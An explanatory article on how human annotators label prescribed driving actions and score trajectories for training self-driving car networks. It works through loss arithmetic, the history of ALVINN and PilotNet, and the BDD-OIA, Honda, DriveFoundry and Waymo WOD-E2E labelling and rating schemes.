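# Human-prescribed driving actions as training labels for self-driving cars

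## What a prescribed driving action is and how a network learns from it

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car. In current systems, much of that software is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train the network, engineers assemble examples that each pair an input, such as a camera image, with a label, which is the output the network should produce. A training program then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the labels. A prescribed driving action is one kind of label. A person called an annotator looks at an image or a short clip and names the action the car should take there, such as stopping at a sign or keeping to a speed limit.

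Driving data also contain other kinds of labels that look similar in a spreadsheet but mean quite different things. A single image is enough to distinguish them.

### One image, four labels

A camera behind the windscreen photographs an empty crossroads with a stop sign on the right. The driver slows to 5 km/h and rolls through.

The simplest label for this picture is an object label, "stop sign". The annotator is claiming only that a stop sign is there. The label is false if the red octagon is part of an advertisement. If the sign faces the side road and does not apply to this car, the label is still true, but it implies nothing about how to drive.

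A recorded action comes from the car's own measurements of speed, pedal use, steering and position. If a driver slows to 5 km/h at a stop sign and continues, the car records exactly that. The driver has broken the rule, but the record is accurate unless a sensor is faulty or a clock is badly synchronised.

The prescribed action, "stop", is the annotator's claim about what the car should do, and no instrument can check it. It can only be judged against a standard, which may be traffic law, a labelling guideline (written instructions for choosing the right label) or the annotator's own sense of good driving. Under traffic law, "stop" is correct here. It would be wrong if the sign belonged to the side road, and debatable if a police officer stood in the junction waving cars through. The recorded and prescribed actions for the same picture can therefore contradict each other and both be correct,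 because the first describes what the driver did and the second what the driver should have done.

Finally, a person can grade several options without naming any action. A rater looks at several trajectories, each a path and speed for the next few seconds, and scores them. A smooth halt at the line might get 9, the slow roll 4, and an emergency stop thirty metres short of the sign 2. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has released scores from 0 to 10 for part of a public dataset described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Scores are wrong when they misstate how good each trajectory is by the rater's standard, and the most serious errors put a worse trajectory above a better one.

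### One training step

Suppose the action list, the fixed set of permitted answers, contains only "continue", "slow" and "stop", and the annotator chose "stop" for an image. The image and the word "stop" make one training example. The network turns the pixels into a raw score for each action. Early in training, these might be 1.0 for "continue", 0.5 for "slow" and 0.2 for "stop". A standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities of 0.486, 0.295 and 0.219, which add up to one, so a car that took the most likely action would continue instead of stopping.

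The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the label. When the network chooses among named actions, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled action. Here the network gave "stop" a probability of 0.219, so the loss is −ln(0.219), or 1.52. If it had given "stop" a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01.

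An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and the training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Millions of weights are too many to follow by hand, so this example treats the three raw scores as if they were the weights. The slope of the loss for each score is its probability minus its target, which is 1 for "stop" and 0 for the other two, so the slopes are 0.486, 0.295 and −0.781. Subtracting half of each slope from its score gives new scores of 0.757, 0.352 and 0.591. This raises the probability of "stop" to 0.337 and lowers the loss to 1.09. A second step of the same kind raises the probability to 0.457, making "stop" the most likely answer. In practice the steps are far smaller, and thousands of other images also change the same weights between one stop sign and the next.

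The recorded action for the same image is closest to "slow" on the list. With that label, the same arithmetic raises "slow" from 0.295 to 0.421 and lowers "stop" from 0.219 to 0.197. The calculation does not depend on whether the label is right. When a dataset mixes both labels on similar images, training pushes the weights in conflicting directions.

Other kinds of label need a different loss. When more than one action may be permissible, the network can give a separate yes or no for each. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset labelled this way. When the label is a number, the loss is usually the squared difference between the label and the network's output. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) expresses steering as one divided by the turning radius in metres,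 so that driving straight is zero. A driver following a curve with a 50-metre radius supplies the label 0.02. If the network outputs 0.03, the squared error is 0.0001.

### Matching stored labels and driving live

A low loss means that the network's outputs resemble the stored labels, but it is weak evidence that the car can drive. An open-loop test only compares outputs with stored data, and whatever the network outputs for the stop-sign image, the next image comes from the original recording. In a closed-loop test, the car's own actions determine what happens next, so a car that brakes late ends up past the line and has to continue from there. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car.

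A network's results on stored data and in live driving can differ widely. *Ignition* (2018), a small student-scale project in a racing game, reports an average error on stored data of about 10 on a scale from −100 to 100 for steering, throttle and brake, which looked tolerable. In live driving, the first version of the network tended to brake gently on the starting line, and once someone had moved the car forward, it rarely got past the first corner without hitting a wall. This was partly due to a problem specific to the project, in which almost all the throttle and brake labels were at the two extremes while the network's outputs settled in the middle. A more general cause is that small errors carry a car into positions that no recording covers, where the next error is likely to be larger.

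Bojarski and colleagues tested their 2016 network in a closed-loop simulator before taking it on the road. The simulator replayed real video and shifted each frame to match where the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator recorded an intervention and counted six seconds as non-autonomous driving. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore meant 90% autonomy.

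### Where each label enters a car

A modular system divides driving among separate programs. A perception network, trained on object labels, finds signs, lanes and other road users. Another component predicts how the other road users will move, and a planner chooses the car's trajectory. In the classical version, engineers write the planner's rules by hand, such as braking to a halt at the line if a stop sign applies to the car's lane. "Stop" is therefore a rule in the code that covers every stop sign, not a training label. Public datasets reflect the demand for object labels in such systems. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 265 datasets, a large portion of which were for perception.

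Engineers can inspect each part of a modular system after a failure. But Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) argued in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that hand-made interfaces between modules fail to pass on everything the next stage needs. An end-to-end system has no such interfaces and is trained as a whole to map sensor input to driving. No one has to label stop signs for it, because if the drivers in the recordings stop at red octagons, the network can learn from speed and pedals alone that red octagons matter. The 2016 network similarly learned to respond to the outline of the road with the steering angle as its only training signal. Recorded actions are the natural labels because every drive produces them without extra work, but prescribed actions can replace them without changing the training procedure.

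Engineers have difficulty finding out why an end-to-end network did what it did. Waymo gives this as its reason for adding a separate onboard validation layer, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. A norm such as "stop at stop signs" may therefore affect how a car drives both through the training data and through a check on the network's output.

Vision-language driving models can also learn from prescribed actions. Engineers build them by adapting a network already trained on images and text so that it produces driving as well as words. *GRAVA* (2026) outlines the usual sequence: supervised training on annotated examples, imitation of demonstrated driving, and in many cases reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and a formula computes a reward for the results. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language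 Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) uses these methods together in one system. Its supervised stage combines a loss on predicted actions with a loss on written explanations of the scene, and it scales each weight change by 0.00002, compared with 0.5 in the stop-sign example above. Its reinforcement stage generates four candidate trajectories for every example and compares their rewards.

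In a model of this sort, a person's "stop" can enter as text, in a caption or the answer to a question, and that text does not necessarily control how the car drives. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise existing models for relying on question-and-answer and written-reasoning data that train linguistic reasoning more than planning. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and uses them in an advisory role, to provide what it calls semantic "hints", for example when an officer is directing traffic by hand.

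### From copied steering to current training data

ALVINN, a network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, is the usual starting point for accounts of learning to drive from examples. Its first version learned from computed steering directions, though later writers often say it learned from a human driver. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained it on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with a turn calculated to bring the vehicle back to the middle of the road. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Learning from a person at the wheel was still only a hope. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, achieved it. After less than five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could take over at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour.

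A network that learns by copying a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never sees how to get back there. Pomerleau's solution, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, was to use software to shift each camera image sideways fourteen times and change the steering label to suit each new position. In 2016 the NVIDIA team did something similar with about 72 hours of recorded driving. For images that showed the car off-centre or askew, it changed the label to one that would return the car to its proper place within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network then steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads.

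No driver performed those corrective movements. A formula supplied them, so even the classic examples of learning from recorded steering used some prescribed actions. Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that training on the driven path, combined with shifted images, had led to poor driving on real roads, and that NVIDIA had switched the training target to the lane's centre line as marked by human labellers. In the same year, Xu, Yang and colleagues objected that predicting only what the driver did creates a "false impression that only that action was possible", and asked people which actions the car could take.

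These systems are now historical, but developers still train networks to copy human driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page supporting the company's application for European approval, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day. Automated pipelines select the most valuable samples, according to the article, though someone still has to decide which human driving counts as high quality.

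Waymo writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on manual driving data, but that its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A program called the Critic flags poor driving in the autonomous mileage, and Waymo generates better alternatives as new training data. It also trains its driving system by reinforcement learning in simulation. NVIDIA's newest design, Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, reasons step by step about a scene. Nikkei Business's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit, describes how a conventional system and a reasoning system in the car each produce a trajectory and an arbitration layer selects one. Some research now drops human trajectories altogether. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) trained a planner by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds built from driving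 logs, then trained a camera-only network to copy that planner.

It is hard to tell how much the commercial systems use prescribed actions. Waymo mentions "auto-labelers", programs that categorise its recordings, but doesn't identify in either post the people who label or check data, or the instructions they follow. NVIDIA published the weights of Alpamayo 1 but not its training recipe or the 80,000 hours of curated driving used to train it, as KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out. Most of the detailed public evidence on how people choose these labels therefore comes from research datasets, and it may not apply to what companies do internally.

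When people prescribe actions, the labels can go wrong in three ways. Competent annotators may disagree because the scene allows more than one reasonable action or because the guideline doesn't settle the case. An annotator may also make a mistake, such as overlooking a half-hidden sign. NVIDIA's PilotNet team found that a few mislabelled segments in critical places were enough to cause unexpected failures. Finally, every annotator may correctly follow a questionable instruction, such as keeping the car to the posted speed limit when all the surrounding traffic is moving faster.

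## How annotators choose an action for an image

Before an annotator picks "stop" for an image, other people have already decided which clips need labels, which actions are on the list, what the guideline advises in awkward cases and how much of the scene the annotator sees. For the 2020 dataset BDD-OIA (BDD Object Induced Actions), Xu and colleagues asked people what a car could do. The network trained on it is long out of date, but the paper covers most of these choices and tests whether extra labels help.

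### Selecting the clips

For most of a drive the car moves forward, so a random sample of footage would give annotators very little to decide. Xu and colleagues therefore searched BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving videos, for crowded scenes. They kept clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, in varied weather and at different times of day. This left 22,924 five-second clips. The images show an average of 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles, compared with 1.2 and 9.7 in BDD100K as a whole.

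On the dataset's web page, Xu and colleagues word the rule differently, as more than five pedestrians *or* more than five vehicles. A motorway jam with no pedestrians qualifies only under this wording. An empty crossroads with a stop sign qualifies under neither, so a network trained only on BDD-OIA has no examples of a deserted road where the sign is the only reason to stop.

### Fixing the list and writing the guideline

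The list has four actions: "move forward", "stop/slow down", "turn left" and "turn right". The original plan had six, with separate entries for left and right lane changes. Xu and colleagues write that they merged lane changes with turns because BDD100K offers very few opportunities to turn, and separate entries would have left the dataset badly unbalanced. As a result, turns and lane changes share a label although they are quite different manoeuvres.

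The published table lists 12,491 clips for "move forward" and 10,432 for "stop/slow down". It also lists 838 lane changes and 5,064 turns to the left, and 1,071 lane changes and 5,470 turns to the right. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reason for the merger, since there are at least five times as many turns as lane changes on each side.

Annotators also chose from 21 explanations. Three go with moving forward (a green light, following traffic, a clear road), six with stopping, and twelve with the left and right actions, such as a solid line or an obstacle in the next lane. Xu and colleagues argue that a short list is enough because only a few objects in any scene should change what the car does, and that engineers can add rare causes, such as a broken tree limb in the road, as they come up. Annotators used some explanations far more often than others, with "traffic light is green"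 appearing 7,805 times and "no lane on the left" 150 times. The counts for "obstacle: rider" (5,255) and "obstacle: person" (163) look wrong, since the scenes were selected partly for their pedestrians. The table's rows could be in the wrong order.

A labelling guideline has to define what ticking an action means. Ticking "turn left" could mean that the law allows a left turn here, that there is room for one in the next few seconds, or that the car's route goes that way. Annotators also need to know whether to tick "stop/slow down" whenever slowing would do no harm, or only when the car has to slow. Xu and colleagues do not report what instructions the annotators received, how many people labelled each clip, or what happened when annotators disagreed.

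### Recording the choice

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the clips. Each clip has a row of four zeros and ones for forward, stop or slow, left and right, in that order. If the car may stop or change to the left lane, the row is [0,1,1,0]. A second row of 21 zeros and ones holds the explanations. The first row is an acceptable set, a type of label also used in the driving dataset CoLT-Drive. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) read the rows the same way in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, where [1,1,0,0] means that the car can move forward or slow down. They knew of no other public driving dataset with labels of this kind, and first trained their own network on unlabelled images because action labels are expensive.

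Annotators probably allowed both "move forward" and "stop/slow down" in 622 clips and neither in 623. These estimates come from comparing the paper's totals with a volunteer's repackaged version of the files, which has a single action per image and is documented in Voxel51's *BDDOIA Safe/Unsafe Action Dataset for FiftyOne*. Across its three parts, the repackaged version has the same 12,491 images for "forward" as the paper but only 9,810 for "stop", which is 622 fewer. The most likely reason is that the conversion kept only the first permitted action in each row, and so dropped "stop" from the clips where annotators allowed both. If so, it is a coincidence that the published totals for the two actions add up to 22,923, one fewer than the number of clips, and not a sign that nearly every clip received exactly one of the two.

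Annotators marked both going on and slowing down as allowed in under 3% of the clips, though a driver who may go on can usually also slow down a little without harm. Most annotators seem to have put a 1 in the second position ("stop/slow down") when the car had to slow, but a 1 in the third ("turn left") when it merely could.

Voxel51's repackaged version also lists an "unsafe" action for every image, which the conversion produced by swapping forward with stop and left with right. If the car may go forward in an image, stopping is therefore listed as unsafe, although no annotator judged that. The files also contain a fifth category, "confuse", which covers 30 images of uncertain situations.

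### Whether explanations help the network choose

Each position in the two rows is a separate yes-or-no question, and each gets its own cross-entropy loss. Xu and colleagues add up the four action losses to get L_A and the 21 explanation losses to get L_E, then train the network on

L = L_A + λL_E

where λ sets how much the explanations count. Suppose the label is [0,1,1,0] and the network gives the four actions probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The losses are −ln(0.7), −ln(0.8), −ln(0.4) and −ln(0.9), or 0.357, 0.223, 0.916 and 0.105, which add up to 1.60. Over half of that comes from the left turn, which the annotator allowed and the network thought unlikely. If the explanation losses add up to 3.0, the total is 1.90 when λ is 0.1 and 4.60 when λ is 1.

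The network starts with an object detector already trained on BDD100K. It scores the detected objects for relevance, combines the top ten with features of the whole image, and outputs a yes or no for each of the 25 questions. Its only input is the last frame of each clip. Xu and colleagues trained it on 16,082 images and tested it on 4,572, changing only λ between runs. They measured success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the proportion of the network's yes answers that match the annotators' with the proportion of the annotators' yes answers that the network also gives.

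| F1 score | λ = 0 (no explanations) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.784 | 0.829 |
| Stop/slow | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.781 |
| Left | 0.419 | 0.504 | 0.562 | 0.630 |
| Right | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.634 |
| Mean of the four | 0.632 | 0.672 | 0.686 | 0.718 |
| Overall | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.734 |

Training with explanations raised the overall score from 0.675 to 0.734, with the largest gain for the left action. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explanations directly linking an action to its reason. Without them, a network trained to slow down at a red light has to learn from the images that the light is the reason. They expect explanations to help most for actions with few examples, which is consistent with the large gain for the left action.

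The improvement is probably real, since the overall score rises at every step. Its size is less certain, because the paper gives one figure per setting with no measure of variation between runs, and the score for "forward" goes up, down and up again. The cause is also uncertain. An annotator who ticks "traffic light is green" has more or less repeated that the car may go forward, so the explanations may help partly by repeating the action label. Training on 21 other facts about each image would have helped test this. The network's explanations also never became good, scoring 0.422 at best.

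Xu and colleagues also compared these labels with recorded actions. They used BDD100K's motion-sensor data to work out the one action each driver took. The resulting training set had 6,773 images for forward, 4,258 for stop, 111 for left and 94 for right. A network trained on it scored 0.133 on left and 0.261 on right, against 0.522 and 0.594 for a network trained on sets of acceptable actions. Xu and colleagues conclude that recorded actions produce cars that "do not know when it is possible to turn", which is plausible with so few examples of turning. But the network trained on recorded actions had the higher overall score, 0.715 against 0.665, which their discussion leaves out. The two scores are also not strictly comparable, because one network was trained to predict what the driver did and the other what a driver could do.

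### Labelling what the driver did

Many action labels made by people describe a drive. In *Toward Driving Scene Understanding*, Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues present a Honda dataset of 104 hours of driving around San Francisco, recorded in 2017. Its labels have four layers. The goal-oriented action is what the driver is doing to follow the route, such as turning left. The stimulus-driven action is a reaction to something on the road, and can only be "stop" or "deviate". The cause is the reason for that reaction, and attention marks road users the driver has to watch, such as a pedestrian near the lane. If a driver waits behind a queue before turning left, annotators record a left turn, a stop and "congestion" at the same time.

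Two annotators worked through each session independently, using video-labelling software called ELAN. A third merged their work into one version, and an expert at Honda reviewed the result. In a check on ten sessions, the third annotator and the expert agreed on 98% of the behaviour labels. That figure measures agreement between two experienced people at the end of the process, not between the first two annotators. Ramanishka and colleagues call marking when an action starts or ends a subjective judgment, and they leave open how consistently people do it.

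In *PathGAN*, Choi, Han and colleagues (2020) had three people who had driven the test car label their own driving. The drivers assigned one of nine actions to every frame of about 21 hours of recordings, in a Korean dataset called ETRIDriving. *PathGAN* describes its annotation guideline, which Xu and colleagues do not. To find the first and last frame of an action, annotators were to consult the camera image, the turn signal, the steering angle and the car's path. The turn signal can reveal a lane change before the car starts to move sideways.

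When no action fitted, annotators could choose "Unable to define", and the team left those frames out of training and testing. This keeps forced guesses out of the data, but it also means that test scores don't measure how a network handles the frames people found hardest to label.

Annotators labelled every frame, but each training example was a 20-metre path that could contain some frames labelled "go" and others labelled "turn right". In training, Choi and colleagues picked one of the path's frame labels at random, which was usually the more common one. In testing, they always used the most common label.

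In both datasets, annotators labelled what they saw the driver do, and neither group asked them whether the driving was right. If the driver rolls through a stop sign at 5 km/h, a Honda annotator can correctly record "intersection passing" and no stop. A network trained to reproduce that label learns to recognise driving actions, not to judge whether they were right.

### Grading every action, or attaching a reason to each

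For *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) showed people an image with a short text summary and had them grade each of ten actions as "unsafe", "safe" or "reasonable". An action is "unsafe" if it would probably lead to a collision, a broken rule or a hazardous interaction. It is "safe" if it is legal and physically safe but a reasonable driver would not choose it, such as braking to a halt on a clear road with nobody behind. It is "reasonable" if it is safe and a reasonable driver probably would choose it. The middle grade lets annotators distinguish what a car may do from what it ought to do, which BDD-OIA annotators cannot record.

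The team used these labels only for testing. They drew 1,275 pairs of scene and action from the graded actions, 425 for each grade, and asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to reproduce the grades. It correctly identified 24% of the reasonable actions and labelled 37% of them unsafe. When a program supplied similar cases from crash reports and ordinary driving, GPT-4o identified 53% of the reasonable actions, but the share of unsafe actions it identified fell from 72% to 50%. Patrikar and colleagues needed more than two grades to measure how well the model distinguishes sensible manoeuvres from merely harmless ones. Because they used equal numbers for each grade, the sample doesn't show how often people find an action reasonable in ordinary traffic.

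The most elaborate scheme is in *DriveFoundry* (November 2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi. Annotators attach every decision to a cause and a period of time. The cause has to be a circumstance, such as "the pedestrian is entering the car's path", rather than just "pedestrian". It can be a motive for the decision, a constraint on it, or both. Lateral decisions (how the car moves sideways) and longitudinal ones (how fast it goes) have separate time ranges, because a driver can start slowing well before steering and stop slowing halfway through the turn.

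Software does much of the work before a person is involved. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. Rules divide the recorded path into simple movements, such as steering left or decelerating.
2. The moments when these movements change become keyframes. People mark further moments when the driver's purpose seems to change.
3. Rules propose causes and decisions for each stretch, using the lane layout, the gap to the car ahead, traffic signals and speed limits.
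4. A vision-language model refines the proposals and writes a sentence of the form "Because [factors], the ego vehicle [decisions]", where "ego vehicle" means the car itself. People then correct the result.

Machine drafts of this kind change the annotator's job from choosing an action to checking one. The nuReasoning dataset also uses them.

*DriveFoundry* allows annotators to cite only causes supported by evidence available when the decision was made. Later events go into a separate record of outcomes. Otherwise, an annotator who has watched the whole clip and knows that a child ran out from behind a van might give the child as the reason for slowing two seconds earlier. A network trained on that label would have to learn to react to something it could not yet see.

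These labels describe what the driver did and also prescribe what a driver should do. Annotators start with the path the car took, so "yield" usually means that the driver yielded. They also flag problems with that path, including breaches of traffic rules, and in some scenes they compare it with alternatives. If a driver rolled through a stop sign, annotators would record that accurately and flag it as a problem.

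| Labels | Actions on the list | What the label is about |
|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA | Move forward; stop or slow down; turn or change lane left; turn or change lane right | What the car may do |
| Honda | Eleven route actions, including turns, lane changes, merging and U-turns; two reactions, stop and deviate | What the driver did, and why |
| ETRIDriving | Go; turn left or right; U-turn; change lane left or right; avoidance; left way; right way | What the driver did |
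| Patrikar and colleagues | Merge, turn or nudge, each left or right; straight; stop; accelerate; decelerate | How good each action would be |
| *DriveFoundry* | Lateral: keep lane, change lane, nudge, merge or split, turn. Longitudinal: search for a gap, pass with lateral movement, proceed with priority, adapt speed, yield, start up, stop for a static constraint, follow the vehicle ahead, track a set speed | What the driver did and why, with a judgement of it and sometimes of alternatives |

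### Where the lists run out

Action labels often leave out where a car should stop or for how long. BDD-OIA uses one label for both easing off the accelerator and waiting a minute at a red light. Patrikar and colleagues separate "decelerate" from "stop", but their annotators use the same label for stopping at the line and stopping thirty metres short of it, though the first may be reasonable and the second absurd. ETRIDriving has no "stop" label. It records paths as points one metre apart, so a car that waits at the line for a minute leaves the same path as one that drives straight across. Honda's annotators mark when a stop begins and ends, which gives the length of the driver's stop but not how long it should have been.

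Xiaomi's scheme comes closest to specifying where the car should stop. Its definition of stopping for a static constraint includes staying stopped at a required point, such as a stop line, and the decision has a time range. But the exact position comes from the accompanying trajectory, which the network learns to plan 6.4 seconds ahead, rather than from the listed action. In a recorded drive, that position is where the driver happened to stop.

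An American school-zone sign may set a limit of 20 miles per hour "when children are present". An annotator first has to decide whether a child behind the playground fence counts as present, which only a guideline can settle. None of the five lists includes a speed, so the labels never record the limit itself. If children are present, a BDD-OIA annotator can tick "stop/slow down" and give "traffic sign" as the explanation. If the street is empty, the annotator ticks "move forward" and "road is clear", and the label doesn't record that there was a sign whose condition was not met. The two images then show the same sign with opposite labels, and the network has to learn without help from the labels that the children account for the difference.

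In Xiaomi's scheme, the annotator can name the children as a constraint and give the period for which it holds. To test a cause, annotators change one fact about the scene and ask whether an action becomes possible or impossible, or better or worse than another. Removing the children would show exactly what the sign's condition does. Choosing a decision is still awkward, because a conditional speed limit falls somewhere between two of the options. "Adapt speed" covers road shape and visibility, while "track a set speed" fits an ordinary speed limit fairly well but applies only when there is no other constraint.

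In BDD-OIA, the entry for "left" covers both a lane change and a turn. Suppose the lane to the left is free, but a sign at the junction ahead forbids left turns. The correct entry is then 1 for a lane change and 0 for a turn. Neither value shows the network which manoeuvre the annotator meant, and a car that acted on a 1 might turn illegally. The other four lists keep the two manoeuvres separate.

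Separate entries only help if annotators understand them the same way, and a misleading name can prevent that. *DriveFoundry* calls one longitudinal decision "Proceed with Priority" in its main list but "Overtaking" in its list of definitions, where it is defined as going ahead with the right of way. An annotator who relied on the name "Overtaking" would probably use it only for passing slower cars.

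The right action can depend on the car's speed, which a single image doesn't show. For example, a photograph might show an amber light with the stop line 20 metres ahead. At 20 km/h the car can stop at the line by braking at about 0.8 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. At 50 km/h it would need 4.8, which is hard braking, and many drivers would go on. The labels in BDD-OIA belong to five-second clips, in which the car's motion is visible, but the network received only the final frame. It therefore had to learn "stop" for some images and "forward" for others that look almost the same. Patrikar and colleagues' annotators saw only one image themselves and had to rely on the text summary for any sense of movement.

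A car can have more than one reason to stop. In one of the worked examples in *DriveFoundry*, a truck blocks a junction that also has stop signs, so the car has to wait for the truck but would have to stop even without it. A plain "stop" label is correct but doesn't show that the car must still stop if the truck leaves. Honda's annotators could add a cause. Xiaomi's scheme allows two overlapping decisions, "yield" for the truck and "stop for a static constraint" for the sign, each with its own time range. However, the only longitudinal decision in the example is "yield". The stop signs appear among the key factors and in the written explanation, so a program that reads only the decision labels would miss them.

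## How raters score possible manoeuvres

Most action labels don't specify exactly where a car would stop. A trajectory does, so developers who want people to judge an exact manoeuvre can show them trajectories instead of a list of actions. Scores also suit scenes with more than one good answer. For example, when a scooter falls over in the road ahead, a driver may brake behind it or steer round it. A set of acceptable actions can include both, but scores can also record that one is better.

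### From driving logs to three trajectories

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds, each showing a rare event such as a flock of birds on the road or a car driving against traffic. Xu and colleagues at Waymo (a different team from the one that made BDD-OIA) found these events by searching driving logs with hand-written rules and a language model. In a trial on 6.39 million miles, the software kept 6,888 miles. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a public contest based on the data, puts the frequency of such events below 0.003%, which the trial doesn't support.

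The team released raters' scores for the 479 validation recordings, which other groups can use to check their planners during development. It withholds the scores for 1,505 test recordings and uses them to grade the planners those groups submit.

Raters score each recording at a single moment, the critical frame, which people also choose. They watch the whole clip, determine the correct driving decision, find the earliest moment at which the cameras show the event, and write down their reasons. The instructions also ask for a frame in which the car has already begun to respond. These two requirements can conflict, because a driver may brake a second after a box on the road comes into view. Xu and colleagues want to avoid a bias from the car's earlier motion. But planners receive the past four seconds of motion as input, so if the car has begun to respond by the critical frame, that input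 may already include the start of the driver's response.

A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories for the critical frame. A program groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and takes a varied sample, typically the leftmost, middle and rightmost of a group, which usually leaves fewer than 12. The rater picks three of these. At least one must be a good way to drive, and the others should show different behaviour that may be worse. Raters can only score trajectories the model has generated, so they cannot favour waiting for a cyclist if none of the trajectories waits long enough.

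Unlike Xiaomi's annotators, Waymo's raters can use hindsight. Their viewing tool covers the full 20 seconds, and they can step forward to see how each option would have fitted with what the other road users did next. A rater could therefore mark down a trajectory for a danger that the planner could not have predicted. The other road users also keep to their recorded paths whichever option is being scored, so a cyclist who braked for the real car still brakes even if that option would have left the road clear.

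### What each fault costs

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety (such as a collision or near miss), legality or reaction time, and 1 point each for needless braking and inefficiency, such as hesitating or overreacting to something far away. The deductions add up. The table applies them to a few combinations of faults, counting each type once.

| Faults in the trajectory | Points off | Score |
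|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Needless braking | 1 | 9 |
| Breaks a traffic law | 2 | 8 |
| Needless braking and inefficiency | 2 | 8 |
| Unsafe and illegal | 4 | 6 |
| Unsafe, illegal and late to react | 6 | 4 |
| All five types | 8 | 2 |

A trajectory whose only fault is breaking a traffic law therefore scores 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a "safe and feasible" trajectory. The driver who rolls through the stop sign at 5 km/h on an empty crossroads gets 8, as does a car that stops thirty metres short of the line with nobody behind it, since its faults are needless braking and inefficiency. The scores of 4 and 2 used earlier to illustrate these two manoeuvres would require much larger deductions. Patrikar and colleagues' annotators would have had to grade the rolling stop "unsafe".

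Leniency about the law is arguably justified in rare events, when a car may have to cross a solid line to get round debris or leave the road to avoid a collision. A low score would then penalise the best manoeuvre available. But the rubric deducts the same 2 points when a driver crosses the line only to save time.

The fixed deduction for safety is harder to defend. A trajectory whose only fault is a collision loses no more points than one whose only fault is a rolling stop, and a trajectory that is both unsafe and illegal scores exactly at the threshold for "safe and feasible". Raters may deduct more only when a trajectory has several faults, to reflect their combined severity. A bad collision will often also involve a late reaction or a broken law, which allows the rater to deduct more. In the published scores, the best trajectory in a scene never falls below 6 but many of the third-placed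 ones do, so raters evidently do give low scores. How low they score a dangerous trajectory still depends heavily on the individual rater. Xu and colleagues don't report how many people scored each trajectory or how closely they agreed.

### Extending three scores to any trajectory

A planner will rarely produce exactly one of the three trajectories that the rater scored. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) extends the raters' scores to trajectories nearby. Each rated trajectory has a rectangular trust region around its position at 3 seconds and another at 5 seconds. A prediction inside the region earns the rater's full score, and outside it the score falls away quickly:

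score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the rater's score, and d is the larger of two ratios, the lengthwise error divided by the lengthwise tolerance and the sideways error divided by the sideways tolerance. If the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values below 1.4 metres per second. Waymo says the lengthwise tolerance is wide because cameras measure depth imprecisely.

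Suppose a trajectory with a rating of 8 starts at 11 metres per second, and at 3 seconds the prediction is 5 metres ahead of it with no sideways error. Then d is 5/4, or 1.25, and the score is 8 × 0.1^0.25, or about 4.5. If the prediction is inside the region at 5 seconds, it scores 8 there, and the mean is about 6.25. The 3-second score falls steeply outside the region, from 8 at an error of 4 metres to 4 at 5.2 metres.

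Four is also the lowest possible RFS, and very different predictions can receive it. In one published example, raters had scored keeping to the lane and changing lanes, and the planner drove fast between the two. It received 4, the same score as a planner that turned right when all three rated trajectories turned left. A 4 can therefore mean that the prediction is terrible, or only that it is unlike any trajectory the raters scored.

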